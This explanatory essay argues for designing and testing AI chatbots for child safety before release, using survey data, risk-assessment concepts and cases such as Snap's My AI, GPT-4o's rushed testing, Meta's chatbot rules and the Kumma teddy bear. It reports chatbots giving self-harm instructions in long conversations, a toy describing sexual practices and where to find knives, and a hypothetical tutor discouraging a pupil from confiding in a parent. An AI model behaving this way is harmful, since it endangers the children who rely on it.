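# Building safety into AI systems before release: the argument, the evidence and the harms to young people

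## What it means to release an AI system before its risks are assessed

An AI chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types or says to it. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle many tasks, from homework to holiday plans. Companion chatbots exist mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. A company releases (or "deploys") a chatbot when it makes it available to people outside the organisation that built it, who can then use it for purposes the company may not have anticipated. Regulators, child-safety groups and AI companies disagree about how much a developer must learn before release about the harm its product could cause, and how much it may learn afterwards by watching people use it. They disagree most sharply over children, who use these products in very large numbers, often while under the companies' own minimum age.

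### How many young people use chatbots

In March 2026, Common Sense Media, an American child-advocacy group, commissioned a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Its report, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 67% had used a chatbot and 86% used or interacted with AI of some kind. In *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, written for the Pew Research Center, Faverio and Sidoti (2025) reported that 64% of the 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in September and October 2025 used chatbots. About three in ten of all the teenagers used them daily.

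The 86% and 67% figures differ because of how AI was defined. Common Sense Media included the AI summaries that now appear in search results, which 75% of the children had come across, many of them presumably without looking for AI.

The overall figures, 67% in the Common Sense survey and 64% in the Pew survey, make the results look closer than they are. The Common Sense sample includes 9- to 12-year-olds, of whom 58% had used a chatbot, which lowers its average. The share was 71% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds, so for teenagers alone the two surveys differ by roughly nine points. Growth in use over the five months between the surveys may explain part of that gap. Wording may explain more, because Common Sense asked whether children had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried one once, while Pew reported how many "ever use" one, and a teenager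 who had stopped might well answer no. The sampling error is 3.3 points in the Pew survey and 3.8 in the Common Sense survey, and larger for any single age group.

Other surveys found rates from slightly lower to much higher, for similar reasons. A separate Common Sense census of 1,211 children, published in October 2026, asked only about free time and found that 65% had used AI in theirs. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of 9-year-olds in that census had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported the highest figure, 90%, from a survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial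 Intelligence* (2026) explains that those pupils came from 21 schools and districts that already worked with the charity, so the figure represents them better than it represents the country. Use also varies between countries. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that 46% of teenagers in Brazil and 20% in France used AI daily.

It is harder to measure how many young people turn to chatbots for comfort. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of teenagers in the Pew survey had used chatbots for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media asked a looser question, about "discussing your feelings or personal problems", and 37% of the children who used AI had done that, or nearly a third of the whole sample. *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (HealthDay,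 2026) describes a national study of people aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had sought a chatbot's help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A RAND survey a year earlier had put the share at 13.1%. It can also be unclear whether a teenager would call a particular use emotional support. A 15-year-old told NPR, for example, that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

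### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that explains algebra and comments on essays. A 13-year-old boy starts using it in September for help with fractions. By November, although the product has not changed, he is telling it late at night about friends who have stopped speaking to him.

The vocabulary for describing what could go wrong is older than chatbots. Much of it appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards for products and services. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. If the homework chatbot will describe methods of self-harm to anyone who asks, that is a hazard from the day of release, even if nobody asks. *Harm* is the injury itself, which occurs if the boy asks, gets an answer and hurts himself. A product can carry a serious hazard for years without harming anybody,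 so a clean record so far is weak evidence of safety.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC divide likelihood into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that could hurt them, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the injury. As an invented example, suppose 200,000 pupils use the homework chatbot and 12% of them, or 24,000, confide in it. If 1% of those pupils mention self-harm in a given month, and the chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 5% of those 240, it gives 12 dangerous replies a month. How many end in injury depends on whether a parent, a friend or the chatbot's next message prevents it. The company can make injury less likely at any of these points, by giving pupils less reason to confide in a homework tool, by making dangerous replies rarer, or by bringing in an adult sooner. These figures don't measure severity, and 12 dangerous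 replies about self-harm matter more than 12,000 wrong dates in history essays.

A *risk assessment* is a documented analysis of who could be harmed by a product, how, how badly and how often, and of what the company will do about it. The guide sets out the work in order:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones.
2. Identify the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
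3. List the hazards that arise in either.
4. Estimate the risk from each and judge whether it is tolerable, meaning that society accepts it in that context.
5. Reduce any risk that is not tolerable, and go round again.

At step 2, the company has to include the boy in its assessment, even though it built a homework tool and he is not doing homework. ISO/IEC define foreseeable misuse as use the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", and they name children among the people whose behaviour counts. Surveys find that between one in eight and one in three young people talk to a chatbot about their troubles, so the company should expect some of its users to do the same.

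### No assessment, a hurried one, and one that managers overruled

People often say that a maker released a product "without assessing the risks". This can mean at least three things, and any of them could have happened in the boy's case.

A company can test a chatbot extensively without assessing its risks. Suppose its staff check a schoolwork chatbot against 5,000 textbook problems, time its replies on an old school laptop and confirm that it will not swear. Nobody checks what it does when a pupil changes the subject, because the terms of service restrict it to schoolwork and the team assumes that is enough.

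Suppose the company has a safety team, but a competitor announces its own tutor for the start of term, so the team gets four days for work it had planned to do in six weeks. Adults type 200 single messages in standard English, and the chatbot answers 196 of them acceptably. Nobody tests a conversation that runs for weeks, which is how the boy will use the chatbot, and nobody has time to estimate how often the four failures would recur among real pupils. The team's report has all the right headings, but readers can judge its worth only if it also records the hours spent, the kinds of user the testers imitated and what they left out.

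Overruling a sound assessment is a different failing from releasing a product before its risks are assessed. In this case the team gets its six weeks and finds that in 3 of 50 long trial conversations about loneliness, the chatbot talks the pupil out of confiding in a parent. The team recommends a delay, but the company's contracts with schools begin on 1 September, so the managers launch on time and schedule a repair for November. More testing would not have helped the boy, but someone with the authority to stop the launch might have.

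Releasing an AI system with a known problem can be reasonable. As ISO/IEC point out, all products carry some hazard, and some risk remains after every reasonable precaution. If the team had found only that the chatbot misdates a battle once in a thousand answers, it would have been sensible to launch it and correct the error later. The managers' decision is open to criticism because the finding was grave and because they should have weighed it against a limit set beforehand rather than a contract date.

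The distinction affects which rules would work. A rule requiring every company to file a risk assessment would catch the first launch. It would catch the hurried one only if it also set a minimum for what the assessment covers, and it would not stop managers from overruling their staff. Real launches are hard to classify because an outsider who sees only a release date and a later complaint cannot tell which of these happened.

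### Where a chatbot can be changed

A chatbot is built on a language model, which a developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. The developer can address safety even at this stage by choosing which text to include. For instance, they can leave out pages that describe methods of suicide, though a crude filter may also remove useful medical knowledge. In a further round of training, people or other models write and rate sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. These samples can include replies that give a distressed child a helpline number and encourage the child to talk to an adult. This training makes good replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and a model that behaves well in a short exchange can still go wrong in a long one.

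A small company with a homework product seldom does any of this itself. It pays a large developer to use a finished model and works on the layers around it. The large developer may have tested the model thoroughly, but not as a tutor for 13-year-olds, because that product did not yet exist.

The nearest of those layers is a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. For example, the company might tell the model that it is a tutor for pupils aged 11 to 16 and what to do if one of them seems unhappy. The company can rewrite these instructions in minutes. Filters are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's reply and block or replace text they classify as dangerous. They sometimes block harmless text, such as a biology question about reproduction, and miss dangerous text, such as slang for self-harm.

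Product features come next, and are easy to overlook because they involve no AI. They include the age a user must give at sign-up, whether the chatbot remembers last week's conversation, has a name and a personality, or sends a notification when the pupil has been away, and whether a parent can receive an alert. These choices largely determine exposure. A chatbot that remembers the boy's quarrel with his friends and asks about it the next evening has become something of a confidant, even if its instructions describe it as a tutor.

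Companies can change an AI system after release, and frequently do. They can edit its instructions, retune a filter, add a memory feature or replace the underlying model with a newer one. An assessment therefore covers only the version that was examined, and a later update can bring back a hazard that had been removed. Updates can also upset users. The World Economic Forum's *How to design safer digital systems for children* (2026) notes that changes to the models behind companion chatbots have sometimes left people feeling that they had lost a friend.

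### Safety by design, testing and retrofits

*Safety by design* means choosing a product's data, behaviour, defaults and features before release so as to prevent harm. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began developing an initiative under that name in 2018 (eSafety, 2019), well before the current chatbots, and intended it for online services generally. eSafety's *Safety by Design* describes the aim as "anticipating, detecting and eliminating online harms before they occur", and contrasts this with adding safeguards after something has gone wrong. Sceptics make the same distinction. Howell (2026), in *Is "Safety by Design" Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, describes a choice between taking precautions before harm occurs and repairing it afterwards, and doubts, as her title suggests, how far precautions can go.

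For the homework chatbot, safety by design might mean deciding at the outset that it will keep no memory of personal matters and have no personality that users could grow attached to. *Pre-deployment testing* checks such decisions. Testers pose as a lonely 13-year-old over several weeks of messages before launch, while the results can still delay, change or stop the release. Testing finds hazards but does not remove them. If the company tests only in the last two weeks before launch, it may find a fault in the basic design when it only has time to add another filter.

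A *retrofit* is a safeguard that a company adds to a product already in use. The term refers to when the safeguard is added, which is easily confused with how deeply it changes the product. ISO/IEC rank protective measures by depth, with safer design first, then guards, then information for the user, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. In the homework chatbot, these measures would be leaving out the memory feature, filtering, and a notice saying that the tutor is not a counsellor. A filter in place at launch is a guard but not a retrofit. If the company removes the memory feature six months later, that is a retrofit even though it changes the design deeply.

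A safeguard can be new to users and still be a retrofit. Suppose a company announces in March that parents will now receive an alert when a pupil writes about self-harm. The company may fairly advertise the feature as new, but pupils have been using the chatbot without it since September. A safeguard is a retrofit if it arrives after the hazard has reached the people it is meant to protect, so one announcement can include both a retrofit and safety by design. If the company also launches a voice mode in March with a time limit built in from the start, the limit is safety by design for the dangers peculiar to voice, while the parental alert is six months late. The alert may still be good, perhaps better than anything the company could have written in September, because the company now has half a year of real conversations to learn from.

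## The argument for building safety in, premise by premise

The homework company may well write a better parental alert in March than it could have written in September. Why, then, should it hold up the launch to try? The usual reasons add up to an argument with six premises:

1. Companies release AI products before assessing their risks.
2. Early release exposes young people to serious harm.
3. The companies could have foreseen that harm.
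4. Design choices made before release can reduce it.
5. Tests before release can reveal much of what remains.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the cost of waiting.

The conclusion is that companies should design and test their products for safety before they release them.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If companies already assess risks before release (1), critics should instead object to poor assessments, or to managers who ignore good ones. If few young people come to serious harm (2), precautions take time and money and achieve little. A company that could not have foreseen the harm (3) deserves less blame for its first product, but that excuse no longer holds once a chatbot has hurt children in a particular way, because the next company can foresee the same harm.

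If design choices made little difference (4), a company could still learn from a test that it shouldn't launch, but it would have to choose between a dangerous product and none. If tests revealed little (5), designers could still leave out features they knew to be risky. They would discover the other dangers only by watching real users, which is a reason to start with a small number of users. If waiting does more harm than good (6), the company should launch even if all the other premises are true.

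The list also omits a value judgement, that the company should be the one to act. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology think tank in Washington, recommends parental controls, digital literacy and a system for flagging child users. It opposes content restrictions, time limits and a ban for minors, but it also calls on policymakers to address conversations in which a child talks of suicide. One can accept that chatbots endanger some children and still dispute how much of the remedy should be built into the product.

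### Removing a hazard before guarding against it

The premise about design owes a good deal to industrial safety, where engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the American public health agency, has five levels:

1. Elimination removes the hazard altogether.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink for a solvent-based one.
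3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep it away from workers.
4. Administrative controls, such as training and rest breaks, change how people work.
5. Protective equipment, such as gloves, goes on the worker.

The measures near the top of the ranking need little human effort to work. Removing a solvent from the building protects everyone from its fumes, whereas gloves protect only people who wear them correctly every time. According to CDC, elimination and substitution are the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while engineers are still designing it.

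Product makers use the shorter sequence of design, guard and warning that ISO/IEC recommend. The CPSC, the American consumer product regulator, gives small businesses similar advice as good practice, not as a legal requirement. The sequence can still matter in court, where plaintiffs' experts often cite it to argue that a manufacturer should have chosen a safer design over a guard or a warning, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*.

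The homework company could also use substitution, by having the chatbot replace the model's reply with one written by clinicians when a pupil mentions self-harm. CDC advises checking substitutes for new risks, and one risk here is that a pupil who gets a stock reply may stop confiding in anyone. Parental controls and digital literacy are more like workplace training and gloves, but at home no supervisor checks that anyone uses them.

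The comparison with factories has a weak point. A print shop can stop using its solvent and keep printing, but a chatbot uses the same ability to discuss *Romeo and Juliet* with a 13-year-old as it does to discuss suicide with him, and it wouldn't be a useful tutor without that ability. The company can still remove features such as memory or a flirtatious personality with little effect on how well the chatbot helps with homework.

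Companion chatbots are a harder case because the company is selling the emotional bond itself. A contributor to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, wants "categorical limits on design and deployment" for some AI systems, arguing that the harms arise from the companies' incentives and the technology itself rather than from faults that can be patched. For such a product, elimination may mean not offering it to children at all.

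### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty in controlling new technology. At first people can change a technology easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people know the harm, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

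The second half of the dilemma is a reason to act early, but the first half counts against the premise that companies could have foreseen the harm. The first half also counts against early design and testing, because if people can't foresee a danger, designers don't know what to leave out and testers don't know what to look for.

Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that Collingridge preferred technologies that stay easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly, the remedy is cheap and the mistake does little damage in the meantime. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle.

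A chatbot does well by most of those standards, because its maker can rewrite its instructions in minutes. But correcting the product doesn't undo what it has already done. Even if the company deletes the memory feature tomorrow, the boy may already have given up on his friends. A company that earns more from longer conversations may also be slow to delete it. Genus and Stirling add a criticism relevant to children: Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but he did not explain how to identify them or give them any influence.

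The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* draws on four decades of environmental and safety regulation to answer Collingridge. It accepts that his dilemma is real but finds that regulators have often coped with it, because a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what its exhaust contains. Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered ways of causing harm, risks that depend on how people behave, and technologies with broad, ill-defined uses.

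The premise that harms from chatbots are foreseeable is stronger for dangerous instructions than for emotional dependence. Existing knowledge was enough to expect that a distressed teenager who receives instructions for self-harm might follow them. It was much harder to know how a year of nightly conversations with an affectionate program would affect a 13-year-old.

### The cost of late fixes

Software engineers have their own reason to act early, since late repairs supposedly cost far more. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, put the cost of fixing a problem after delivery at "often 100 times" the cost of fixing it during early design, but closer to five times for small, noncritical systems. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites an earlier estimate of 50 to 200 times for mistakes in a system's requirements, the description of what it should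 do. A plausible explanation is that programmers may write hundreds of lines of code to satisfy one mistaken sentence in the requirements and then have to rewrite them all.

The evidence is weaker than the ratios suggest. Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), an essay by a programmer who values such research, reports that one widely copied chart is attributed to an IBM study that does not exist. *Rubric* traces a similar set of ratios to course notes from 1981.

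*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each defect was introduced and removed, and how many minutes it took to fix. Mistakes in requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix at the first review, 10 minutes when programmers tested individual units and 24 minutes when they tested the whole system. Fix times varied so much between defects that these differences could have been due to chance. Only one comparison showed a significant increase, which was threefold.

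Their study is limited because all the projects used one rather disciplined development method, which the employer of two of the researchers promotes, and the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had reported enormous increases even before delivery, so the effect should have shown up in their data. Computer Things still argues, tentatively, that late fixes cost more for some defects, mainly mistakes in the basic design.

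For chatbots, the argument for early safety work should rest on the harm to children who use the product before a late fix arrives, rather than on these ratios. The ratios measure the developer's costs, and rewriting a chatbot's instructions is cheap at any time.

### Defaults and responsibility

Dealing with such problems from the start also has a precedent in data protection. Ann Cavoukian, then the privacy commissioner of Ontario, developed "privacy by design" in the 1990s. *Privacy by Design* (Cavoukian, 2009) set out seven principles, including that designers should prevent invasions of privacy before they happen and should not leave protection to be "bolted on as an add-on, after the fact". Another is that the default settings should fully protect a person who does nothing. This matters for a 13-year-old, who is unlikely to look through a settings menu.

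Cavoukian also maintained that privacy need not come at the expense of other aims. If the same were true of safety, nobody would need to argue about what is lost by waiting. Safety sometimes requires giving up very little, but an AI tutor that keeps no information about a pupil has no record that he struggles with fractions.

eSafety organises its Safety by Design initiative around three principles: the provider's responsibility, users' empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. It explains the provider's responsibility by stating that "the burden of safety should never fall solely upon the user". This supplies the value judgement missing from the six premises, although "solely" leaves room for parents and schools to carry part of the burden. The principles do not settle how much safety is enough. As Howell notes, they also underpin Australia's minimum age for social media,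 which protects younger children by keeping them out rather than by redesigning the service for them.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the homework company runs 300 trial conversations and sees no dangerous reply. If a critic must prove harm to stop the launch, the launch goes ahead, because the critic has no evidence. But the same result may fall well short if the company has to prove safety. If the 300 conversations are a random sample of real ones, they rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 100. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean conversations.

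Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, argue that the burden of proof should fall on the developer. A regulator would list the risks and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep each risk below its limit. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI's help. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. They point out that regulators already ask for positive evidence of safety for infants' cribs, and that designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

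Besides test results, Wasil and colleagues would have regulators consider what developers know about a model's internal workings, how they trained it, and the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after engineers had seen warning signs on earlier flights. Feynman argued that surviving a fault you don't understand doesn't guarantee that you'll survive it next time.

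The choice of rule matters most when little is known, because the side that doesn't have to prove anything then has the advantage. One practical reason to put the burden on the company is that it can run tests and read conversation records, while a parent usually sees only one child's phone. But a developer may be unable to prove that a harmless product is safe, at least at a price a small firm can pay. Setting the limit above zero makes proof possible, though it can still be expensive. Wasil and colleagues intend their proposal only for advanced AI that could endanger whole societies, so applying it to a homework chatbot goes well beyond what they defend.

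Courts have long used a rule between these extremes that requires companies to take precautions that are reasonable for their cost. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio lost its cargo. Few tugboats carried radios, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. The premise that the harm avoided must outweigh what is lost by waiting is based on the same comparison.

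### When is a delay worth it?

An invented example shows how that comparison might work for a chatbot used by ten million young people. Each week, 1 in 100,000 of them is seriously injured, partly because of the chatbot's replies, which makes 100 injuries a week. If the company takes 20 weeks after release to find and fix the fault, there will be 2,000 injuries. A test before release that led the company to prevent 60% of them would spare 1,200 young people and leave 800 injured.

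The 60% is an assumption, but it is in line with findings on software. Boehm and Basili report that programmers who review each other's work catch between 31% and 93% of the defects, with a median of about 60%. The test would prevent 620 injuries at the lowest rate and 1,860 at the highest. Testers of long, intimate conversations may not do as well as reviewers of code.

Waiting also delays the chatbot's benefits. Suppose that in an average week it also persuades 50 young people in serious trouble to seek help they would otherwise have gone without, and that each of these cases counts for as much as one injury. A six-week delay for testing then means 300 fewer young people seek help, but it prevents 1,200 injuries, so it is clearly worthwhile. At 24 weeks, the lost benefits equal the injuries prevented. The table changes one assumption at a time.

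| Change to the example | Injuries without the test | Injuries the test prevents | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,200 | 24 weeks |
| The test catches 10%, not 60% | 2,000 | 200 | 4 weeks |
| The company finds and fixes the fault in 1 week | 100 | 60 | about 8 days |
| The fault injures 1 user in 10 million a week | 20 | 12 | under 2 days |
| The chatbot helps 250 people a week, not 50 | 2,000 | 1,200 | just under 5 weeks |

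With any one of these changes, the six-week delay would no longer be worthwhile. The number of users doesn't affect the last column, because doubling it doubles both the injuries and the people helped. A wrong decision matters more when there are more users, but their number doesn't show which decision is right. Testing is cheaper per user with a larger audience, since a test costs about the same for ten thousand users as for ten million.

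The result also depends on how heavily one weighs injuries against missed chances of help. If an injury counts ten times as much, every delay in the last column becomes ten times longer, and the six-week test is worthwhile again even when the company can repair the fault in a week. Anyone who thinks no amount of help with essays can outweigh a child's death will accept long delays, but the choice is less clear if the chatbot also saves some children's lives.

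### A medicine, a search engine and a spelling checker

The same reasoning explains why people don't treat all products alike. A medicine can cause severe and permanent injury that may take years to appear, and a patient can't undo a dose already taken. Long trials before sale therefore make sense, even though some patients suffer while they wait. A spelling checker that accepts "definately" embarrasses a few people until the next update, so delaying its release for six months of trials would do its users more harm than the mistake does.

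A search engine is harder to classify. Most of its errors are trivial and its engineers can correct a bad result quickly, so it would be foolish to hold back the whole product until every query worked. But if a page of suicide methods appears at the top of the results, a quick correction cannot help someone who has already acted on the information. It would be reasonable to test the most dangerous queries before launch and improve the others afterwards.

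A chatbot is as easy to correct as a search engine, but its worst failures can be as serious as a medicine's. These failures may also take longer to discover, because they happen in private conversations and a lonely 13-year-old may not realise that anything is wrong. The time to repair a fault includes the time it takes someone to notice it, and in the example most of the 20 weeks might pass before anyone at the company knew about it.

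Different parts of one chatbot can also need different treatment. The homework company could release its fractions tutor in September and correct wrong answers as teachers report them, but hold back the memory feature until testers have spent several weeks posing as a boy who has fallen out with his friends.

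## Are AI products released before their risks are assessed?

Only evidence from real launches can show whether companies release AI products before assessing their risks, and that evidence is patchy. Companies seldom publish risk assessments for their consumer products, so outsiders usually learn how a company decided to launch only when a regulator demands documents, an employee talks to a reporter or a family sues. The best-documented launches are therefore mostly ones that had already gone wrong.

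### Snapchat's My AI

The best-documented case is My AI, a chatbot that the American company Snap added to its messaging app, Snapchat, in early 2023. Snap built it on a model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. British law requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data before starting them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, eventually obtained every version of Snap's assessment. The dates below come from the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

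| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Snap begins to consider a generative AI feature |
| 24 February 2023 | Snap completes its first assessment |
| 27 February 2023 | Snap launches My AI for paying subscribers |
| 13 April 2023 | Second version of the assessment |
| 19 April 2023 | Snap opens My AI to all British users |
| 19 and 26 May 2023 | Third and fourth versions |
| 6 October 2023 | The Commissioner issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
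| 22 November 2023 | Fifth version |
| 21 May 2024 | The Commissioner closes the case |

Snap did assess My AI before launch, but only three days before, at the end of a project that had taken less than two months. It released My AI first to paying subscribers because it sometimes uses them to see how its keenest users respond to a new feature. This small first release was less cautious than it sounds, because the trial group had more than twice the usual share of minors. Between 1 March and 18 April, 35.5% of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17. That age group made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in Britain, according to figures Snap supplied a year later.

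In the preliminary notice of October 2023, the Commissioner formally warned Snap that he was inclined to order it to stop processing British users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment. He had provisionally found that the assessment before launch did not deal adequately with the risks of generative AI, "particularly to children", according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Among other things, he thought Snap had not properly considered advertising aimed at 13- to 17-year-olds, the amount of sensitive information people might type, or whether teenagers would understand what Snap did with that information. He added that nobody should yet conclude that Snap had broken the law.

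In each of the first four versions of its risk assessment, Snap rated harm to 13- to 17-year-olds as "probable" and "significant". It recorded the risk that remained after its precautions as "high" and marked it "accepted". This looked worse than an omission, because Snap's staff seemed to have found a serious risk and the company seemed to have overruled them. A high remaining risk would also have required Snap to consult the regulator before launch, which it had not done.

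Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings on 22 to 24 February had settled on "medium", and that nobody noticed the wrong word as the team carried it from one version to the next. The Commissioner accepted this, although he remarked on inconsistencies in Snap's account and on how such an important error had gone uncorrected through four rounds of a process that Snap called rigorous.

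If the explanation is right, Snap assessed My AI hurriedly. The ICO described the risk analysis in the early versions of the assessment as "cursory", a table of one-word ratings without reasons, though Snap maintained that it kept more detailed analysis in other internal documents. Readers of such a table, evidently including Snap's own staff, could not tell a considered "high" from a typing error.

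The fifth version was much fuller, but by then teenagers had been using My AI for almost nine months. Snap described seven risks, and for each it estimated the likelihood and severity, explained how far its precautions helped, and listed alternatives it had rejected. One risk was that teenagers might tell My AI too much or rely on it for emotional support, "potentially leading to isolation or loneliness". Snap also worked through the 15 principles of Britain's design code for children's services.

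The case ended without a penalty because Snap had by then produced the proper assessment that the proposed order would have required. The Commissioner ruled only on the position as of 22 November 2023, so he did not decide whether the assessment at launch had been lawful. He also did not endorse Snap's conclusions, such as its view that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine.

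Slaughter and May's legal commentary, *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement*, presents the outcome of the Snap case as evidence of a "pro-innovation regulator". The ICO's own *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) urged companies to engage with the risks before bringing products to market. A company could draw the less helpful lesson that if it launches with a thin assessment, it will only have to pay some legal fees and do a better assessment later.

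### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, in May 2024 is the best-known example of a hurried risk assessment, but accounts of the launch often mix what employees told reporters with what plaintiffs allege.

The employees' account comes from a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." Many employees were dismayed, even though they had expected the model to pass.

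A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs these tests, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach, but maintained that a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators ready in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The tests could therefore have changed which model OpenAI launched, but the plan did not provide for a delay. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

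The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 have sued OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch up to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model on the 14th. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

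The plaintiffs cite only unnamed "reports" for the claim about months. The people who spoke to the Post did not say how long the tests should have taken, and the article does not mention a race with Google. The plaintiffs also repeat quotations from the Post, which adds no independent support, and they leave out the preparedness team's view that a week was enough. The employees' own accounts establish only that they were hurried. If Altman did refuse requests for more time, managers also overruled them.

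More time for these tests might not have helped teenagers. The tests were for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. More of this testing would not have shown how GPT-4o responds to a distressed pupil.

OpenAI tested replies about self-harm separately, but apparently with one question at a time. The plaintiffs infer this from results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with a later model, GPT-5. In the self-harm instructions category, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations. On this evidence, OpenAI had skipped the assessment of long conversations rather than rushed it.

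In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for existing tests, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it is less reassuring about dangers that testers discover only by spending time with a model.

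A clearer case of an overruled warning occurred in the same month. By OpenAI's own account, it released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and it withdrew the update within days.

### Meta's written rules

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, deliberately allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, though it forbade them to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the internal document containing these rules, which ran to more than 200 pages and set out the replies that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist.

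The document set the limits of what was permissible. It does not show that Meta wanted romantic conversations with children, or how often they happened. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about these conversations after Reuters asked about them, and called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

Two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots, which teenagers were already using, not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with them, and would limit which characters they could talk to. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters until a new version was ready.

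This case fits none of the three situations. People at Meta had considered the hazard but misjudged what to allow. The mistake belongs to the fourth step of ISO/IEC's procedure, where a company judges whether a risk is tolerable. A law that only required an assessment might not have helped, because Meta could have offered the document as proof that it had considered the risk. Publishing the document might have helped more, since Meta removed the passages soon after a reporter saw them.

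### A teddy bear with a rented model

A product can also escape scrutiny because two companies each leave part of the work to the other. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of several AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One was Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, which ran on GPT-4o by default. Kumma told the testers where to find dangerous household objects such as knives and matches. In longer conversations it also discussed sexual practices in detail.

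OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, so it had little reason to test how GPT-4o would behave inside a toy for a small child. Its rules made outside developers responsible for protecting minors. FoloToy knew that small children would talk to the bear, but it had not trained the model and had limited ways to change it.

A company that rents a model can still add several safeguards of its own. Snap also used OpenAI's technology, and the ICO records that Snap told the model when a user's stated age was between 13 and 17, checked replies against a list of terms, and answered certain queries with vetted information and self-help resources.

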